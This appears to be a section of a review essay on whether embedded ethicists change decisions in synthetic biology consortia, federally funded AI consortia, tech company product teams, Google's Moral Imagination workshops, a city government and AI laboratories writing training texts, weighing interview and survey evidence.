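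Synthetic biologists, who design new biological parts and systems, have also worked with social scientists for years at a time. In 2006 the anthropologists Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett set up Human Practices, a division of a US research centre for synthetic biology. They wanted to help shape the research as well as watch over it. Their 2012 book, *Designing Human Practices*, recounts the experiment and its eventual rejection. In Britain, Andrew Balmer and other social scientists wrote in 2015 about the roles synthetic biologists expected them to play. Some of these roles, such as representative of the public or critic, can let a person comment on a decision without helping to make it.

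Paleri and Hens (2026), in *Imagining an ethics for synthetic biology*, look back on four years of research that included work as embedded ethicists in POSSIBL, a large consortium of synthetic biology laboratories. They found that formal meetings were not enough to build trust. Lunches and chance conversations in the corridor helped more, and some led to joint work on a problem. But a single ethicist served the whole consortium and could not be in every laboratory, and Paleri and Hens doubt that current funding would pay for one in each.

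Paleri and Hens describe a workshop, run with artists, in which scientists worked with fungi and discussed their responsibilities to other living things. They also wrote a guide for ethicists new to this work. The workshop reached the level of deliberation, and the guide may help other projects, but Paleri and Hens name no experiment or research decision that scientists changed. Their article is a short comment making a wider argument, so it may omit such changes, but four years of embedding would be more persuasive evidence if the article reported at least one.

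More money would let a consortium hire more ethicists. *Neurotechnology Governance in the United States*, a review of eight policy documents, finds that some recommend spending at least 5 percent of the BRAIN Initiative's budget on neuroethics. A fixed share would help with the problem in POSSIBL, but it would not ensure that the money arrived before the scientists started or that the ethicists could question the plan.

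### Two federally funded AI consortia

Both of those things went wrong in two large US biomedical AI consortia whose federal funding required them to include ethics. Researchers from the same initiative as Karabin and colleagues read the funding documents, interviewed 17 people involved, and published the results in 2026.

One ethics team planned a community council to advise on how the project collected data. The team could not seat the council for a year because the budget was unavailable. By then data collection had begun, so the project had made its first decisions about whom to recruit and what to collect without the council's advice.

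The consortia's lead investigators had to meet data-collection milestones to keep their funding. Ethics teams had also promised specific work, which did not include dealing with unexpected problems, even though embedded ethicists are there to help with them. When one project was about to release data, its ethicists spent hours writing a statement on protecting privacy instead of working on a study they were supposed to deliver.

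The ethicists' influence also depended on who had authority over the project. One interviewee described a project in which the lead investigator's university held the main grant and the other institutions were subcontractors. Some members wanted to consider smart contracts, programs that can automatically enforce conditions on the use of data. The lead investigator had promised the funder completely open data, so the idea was "off the table" and the ethicists could no longer reopen the matter. Open data may have been the right choice, and another interviewee pointed out that withholding data can also do harm.

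The funder also treated ethics teams as interchangeable. Reviewers had given some of the original teams low scores, so the funder replaced them with highly rated teams from proposals it had turned down. The new teams had planned their research for other projects, did not know their new colleagues, and inherited goals they had not helped to set. Several interviewees described a lack of trust and even hostility. One ethicist held office hours, but hardly anyone came with an ethical question.

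Most of the interviewees worked on the ethics side of the consortia. Eight of the 17 had expertise in ethics, and the data and computer scientists had also taken part in ethics work. The interviews are therefore biased in the opposite direction from the accounts from Washington and Harvard, where people had reason to report success. An ethicist who loses an argument may blame a lack of power when the advice was impractical or wrong, and a lead investigator might describe what happened with the open data differently. The claim that teams were replaced is better supported, because an official at the funding agency also described it.

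Some interviewees had better experiences. One said that the lead investigator's commitment to making sure the team heard and valued ethicists had kept them engaged and able to speak up when necessary. In another case, a data scientist led the ethics work through hackathons (short, intensive group projects) and said these had made participants more inclined to advocacy. No embedded ethicist took part in that work, so it is evidence for committed leadership rather than for embedding. The lead investigator's support in the first case let the ethicist contribute to deliberation without having to fight for a hearing, but neither interviewee described a decision that changed.

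## Ethics staff and product decisions in companies

An ethicist in a company can find a problem with a product and propose a solution, but someone else usually decides whether to change the product. That person is often a product manager, who sets a team's priorities and allocates its time and money. Like the lead investigators in the publicly funded AI consortia, product managers have deadlines, and there may be no time before a launch to make a change that everyone agrees is right.

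### From a concern to a changed product

Suppose a company plans to release a dictation app in 12 weeks. An ethicist tests it and finds that it makes many more mistakes for people with speech disorders. To fix this, the company would have to record more people with such disorders and retrain the model.

The ethicist takes the finding to the product manager, who must find money for the recordings and time for the engineers. If the manager agrees, the fix also has to go into a document the team works from. A product requirements document (PRD) lists what the product must do, while objectives and key results (OKRs) are the goals a team uses to judge its progress. Once the PRD sets a maximum error rate for speakers with a disorder, someone has to measure that rate before release. Without such an entry, the fix depends on people remembering a conversation. Timing also matters, because in week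 1 the team could still collect recordings, but in week 11 it could do little more than add a warning or postpone the release.

Two interview studies describe how companies handled ethical concerns in about 2023. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight companies. In both studies, ethics staff generally lacked the authority to require changes.

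Product teams often asked for advice only after they had trained a model and were about to release it. One scientist joined the work on a major product three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." That company already had well-defined ethics guidelines. Interviewees had better experiences when they joined while the product was still an idea.

Ethics staff had more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. One team got its fairness measure built into the system its company used to compare product versions. Engineers could then see the results, but nobody had to act on them. In one of the clearest cases of a change in practice, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs of a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team kept the feature, which it saw as a selling point, but accepted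 more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

Managers may also ask for proof that ethics staff cannot supply. An intern told Ali and colleagues about working at a company whose income depended on keeping users engaged. The intern's team had to show that the company would lose more money by ignoring harm than by slowing its platform down, and the intern never saw evidence that strong. Reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

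Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), a university article about the study by Ali and colleagues, describes some companies that gave ethics staff a firmer role. Product teams there complete an impact assessment early on, and the ethics team reviews it. If the product has a sensitive use, such as informing bail decisions, and could treat some groups unfairly, the ethics team takes part throughout its development. This comes close to embedding, but the article gives no example of a product that changed because of it. Ali also warns that product teams may check off the steps they are willing to take and ignore the harder ones.

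Many of the people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed admitted that they knew little about how product teams reached their final decisions, so they could not easily judge whether their advice had changed those decisions. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so the interviews may leave out successes as well as failures.

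### How product managers see their role

For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2026), Smith, Luka and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people who work in product management. Ethics staff and engineers tend to see product managers as gatekeepers, who decide whether a concern will delay a product. The product managers described themselves more as guardrails, who uphold standards that senior managers have set. One trusted that colleagues elsewhere in the company had already checked that a tool was responsible to use.

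If an ethicist waits for the product manager to decide, and the product manager assumes that a director or another team has already done so, nobody may decide. Going straight to the director might not help either. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director who had never consulted the company's fairness team and said that ethical problems "rarely surface" in that part of the company, although academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms.

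In the survey by Smith and colleagues, about 80 percent of respondents reported at least one responsible practice. The most common was protecting private data (47 percent), which a manager can often do alone. Fewer had audited generative AI tools (25 percent) or tested them by trying to make them fail (14 percent), both of which take more people and money.

Respondents whose organisations had a policy on generative AI had about 14 times the odds of doing such adversarial testing. Smith and colleagues describe the policy as making the practice up to 14 times more likely, but odds and likelihood differ. If 5 percent of people without a policy did the testing, 14 times the odds would mean that about 42 percent of people with one did, or roughly eight and a half times the share. The policy may not be the cause, since companies that take safety seriously tend to both write policies and test their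 products. All the answers are self-reported, and Google funded the research.

### Ethics as quality or compliance

Ethics staff without authority have to persuade, and many do so by appealing to what the product team already wants. One interviewee told Ali and colleagues that she rarely mentions "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offers to help the team make a better product. In the dictation example, the ethicist could say that the app loses customers when it misunderstands them. Other ethics staff appeal to the law. An interviewee told Ahlawat and colleagues that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, that overrides any objection from executives.

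Research in industry also suggests that ethics work is more likely to change practice when it is useful to the project. Steven Flipse and colleagues took STIR, the programme of laboratory studies, into companies. Lange and colleagues cite this line of work as evidence that even short engagements can change practice when a suitable framework supports them, and that responsible innovation catches on when it clearly advances a project's goals. They mention the results only in passing, however, and changes that advance a project's goals are the ones a company is most likely to make without an ethicist.

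Ethics concerns are harder to address when they affect few customers, involve no breach of the law or cost money to fix. An engineer at a social media company wanted to promote better local content about civic life. The product team resisted because this "little sliver of content" would not improve its main measures of success. Another interviewee, a product manager who works on fairness, said that when fairness harms product results and there is no immediate legal risk, there is "virtually no way to get that work on the road today". Some ethics staff said their companies had moved them to legal compliance, which left them less time to work on explaining AI decisions or giving users more control.

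The quality argument therefore gives ethics staff influence over faults that annoy many customers, but makes it harder for them to raise harms to people who are not customers or to argue that a feature should not exist. Several people told Ali and colleagues about an ethical problem for which the right solution was not to use AI in the feature at all. An ethicist who has promised to improve the product will find it awkward to recommend removing part of it.

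Ahlawat and colleagues also found that ethics staff narrowed their requests because they expected product teams to refuse. Counting accepted recommendations could therefore overstate the staff's influence. If an ethicist has ten concerns but raises only the three whose fixes would also increase sales, and the product team agrees to all three, the company's records will show that it accepted every recommendation.

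Companies gave ethics staff more freedom to change products quickly during public crises, such as elections and periods of unrest. During one such period, an engineer's team developed a way to distinguish types of sensitive content, which led to a broader project afterwards. This is some evidence of lasting change, though the team normally lacked such authority and got it because the company feared bad publicity.

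### Google's Moral Imagination workshops

Google's Moral Imagination programme tried to get ethical commitments into teams' planning documents. Between 2019 and 2025, its facilitators ran more than 70 workshops for about 1,000 participants from product and research teams. A workshop usually lasts one or two days. Beforehand, the facilitators talk to the person who asked for it and write a story about how the team's technology might affect people in the future.

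The workshop has three phases:

- **Reflect:** Participants play the parts of people in the story, such as users, regulators or someone who wants to misuse the technology.
- **Articulate:** They discuss which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects, what they are responsible for and what they do not know.
- **Action:** They write commitments for their OKRs or PRDs. A commitment might be to investigate a risk, change a design or add a review.

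Lange and colleagues studied the programme's records, observed some of the workshops, and interviewed facilitators and participants. They found evidence that when teams put commitments into their planning documents, they kept paying attention to those commitments in later project discussions. Workshops that ended in general discussion "typically left little trace".

This fits what the interview studies found about goals and deadlines, but later discussion may not change the product. One team found a conflict between fairness and its plans for handling more users, and committed to revised objectives for the next development cycle. Lange and colleagues do not say whether it met them. Self-selection may also explain the pattern, because a team whose manager cares about ethics is more likely both to write down a commitment and to return to it.

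A team can also drop the commitments in a plan when the plan changes. Soon after one workshop, a restructuring changed the team's project, and the team eventually shelved its commitments. However, participants had also made a presentation and an internal website, which kept the discussion going and interested neighbouring teams. Here too, teams under pressure to meet launch dates tended to put off taking part, at the point when Lange and colleagues thought it mattered most.

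Lange and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their evidence. Teams volunteered, so the study provides no evidence about teams that had no interest in ethics. It had no formal outcome measures, and facilitators followed up with teams where they could, but not systematically. The researchers analysed only some of the workshops in depth. All seven researchers had ties to Google, and three still worked there and owned stock in its parent company. The researchers describe their conclusions as hypotheses for others to test.

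The workshops are a much lighter intervention than a resident ethicist. Someone who works with a team for months can revisit an issue when the plan changes or an engineer finds that a promised fix is too expensive, which a facilitator who leaves after two days usually cannot do. Lange and colleagues chose the shorter format partly because long embedding may be impractical in a company. Their results are therefore limited evidence of what a resident ethicist would achieve, although they suggest that such a person should get commitments into the team's ordinary documents.

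### An ethics toolkit in a city government

Embedded ethics faces obstacles besides commercial pressure. Rattay, Vakkuri and colleagues (2025), in *Why do we do this?*, observed a technical team in a large European city's government. The city had published a manifesto on responsible data use, spent five years aligning its work with it, and developed its own ethics toolkit and workshops. Conditions were so favourable that the researchers call this a "best case scenario".

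As the team used the toolkit, moral problems became more visible, but people became less certain who should deal with them and felt anxious and frustrated. Rattay and colleagues call this moral stress, a term from psychology for the unease people feel when they doubt they can meet their moral obligations. The city's organisational structures could not deal with this stress.

The study examined people's experience of the toolkit, not whether it improved the city's technology. But it shows that awareness of problems can cause stress when people cannot act on them. An embedded ethicist might relieve this stress by taking problems to someone with authority, or add to it by finding more problems that the team cannot solve.

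### What surveys of developers can show

Surveys reach more people than interviews do, but most of their respondents build software. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) recruited 217 software practitioners through a paid survey site. They did not restrict the survey to AI. They asked people who had reported ethical issues in their employer's software how often "sharing your perspective with higher-level co-workers on ethical issues" influenced the final product. Of the 116 who answered, 24 said rarely and 7 said never, together about 27 percent.

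The other 73 percent gave a more favourable answer, a better result than the interviews with ethics staff might suggest. But respondents were judging their own influence, and the question did not distinguish between a reworded privacy notice and a cancelled product. The results were less encouraging in a survey that Ali and colleagues cite, where 80 percent of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented, although one such recommendation in a whole career would be enough to put someone in that group.

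Olson and colleagues also asked which factor received the most consideration in decisions about new features. The most common answer, chosen by 103 of 180 people, was ensuring high-quality standards. The survey gave performance, safety and accessibility as examples of quality, so the answers cannot show what a company does when making a product faster would make it less safe. Only 22 people chose meeting deadlines, but 14 of them said that deadlines had interfered with how their teams considered ethical issues.

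For *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries. About 68 percent of those with experience of developing AI said they always or often considered AI ethics principles in their work. These answers are evidence at most that respondents thought about ethics, not that this changed their decisions. Only five of the 414 respondents were AI ethicists or members of a legal team.

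Neither survey compares teams that have an embedded ethicist with teams that do not. Asking respondents whether their team has one would not be enough, because a good ethicist could make a team's answers look worse. Developers who learn to notice problems will report more of them. In the survey by Olson and colleagues, more people would then reach the question about influence, including some who had only just begun to raise concerns and had not yet changed anything. The share who answered "rarely" could rise even if the ethicist had improved the product.

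Surveys also make it hard to tell where an idea came from. If an ethicist mentions a risk at lunch and a developer raises it at the next meeting, the developer may truthfully report having influenced the product, and the ethicist's part would be missing from the results.

### Philosophers who write training material

At some AI laboratories, philosophers help write texts that the laboratory uses to train its models. One example is Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which sets out how Claude should behave and why. An ethicist who writes such a text does not have to persuade a product manager to add a feature, because the laboratory uses the text to make the product.

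This also makes part of the effect easier to measure. A laboratory can train one copy of a model with the text and another without it, and compare how the two behave in the same situations. If the copy trained with the text lies less often, and the training was otherwise the same, the text probably made the difference.

That experiment measures the effect of the text but not what the philosophers contributed to it. Without them, the laboratory might have asked engineers or lawyers to write a similar document. To measure the philosophers' contribution, it would have to train another copy of the model on that document and compare the results. If both copies behaved equally well, the laboratory would have good reason to write such a text but no evidence that philosophers should write it.

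A philosopher could write the text from outside the company, so whether embedding helps is a separate question. A philosopher who works with the training team can see how a model responds to a passage, notice that it follows an instruction too literally, and revise the wording. The fairest test would compare a text revised this way with one that an equally able philosopher submitted and never revised.
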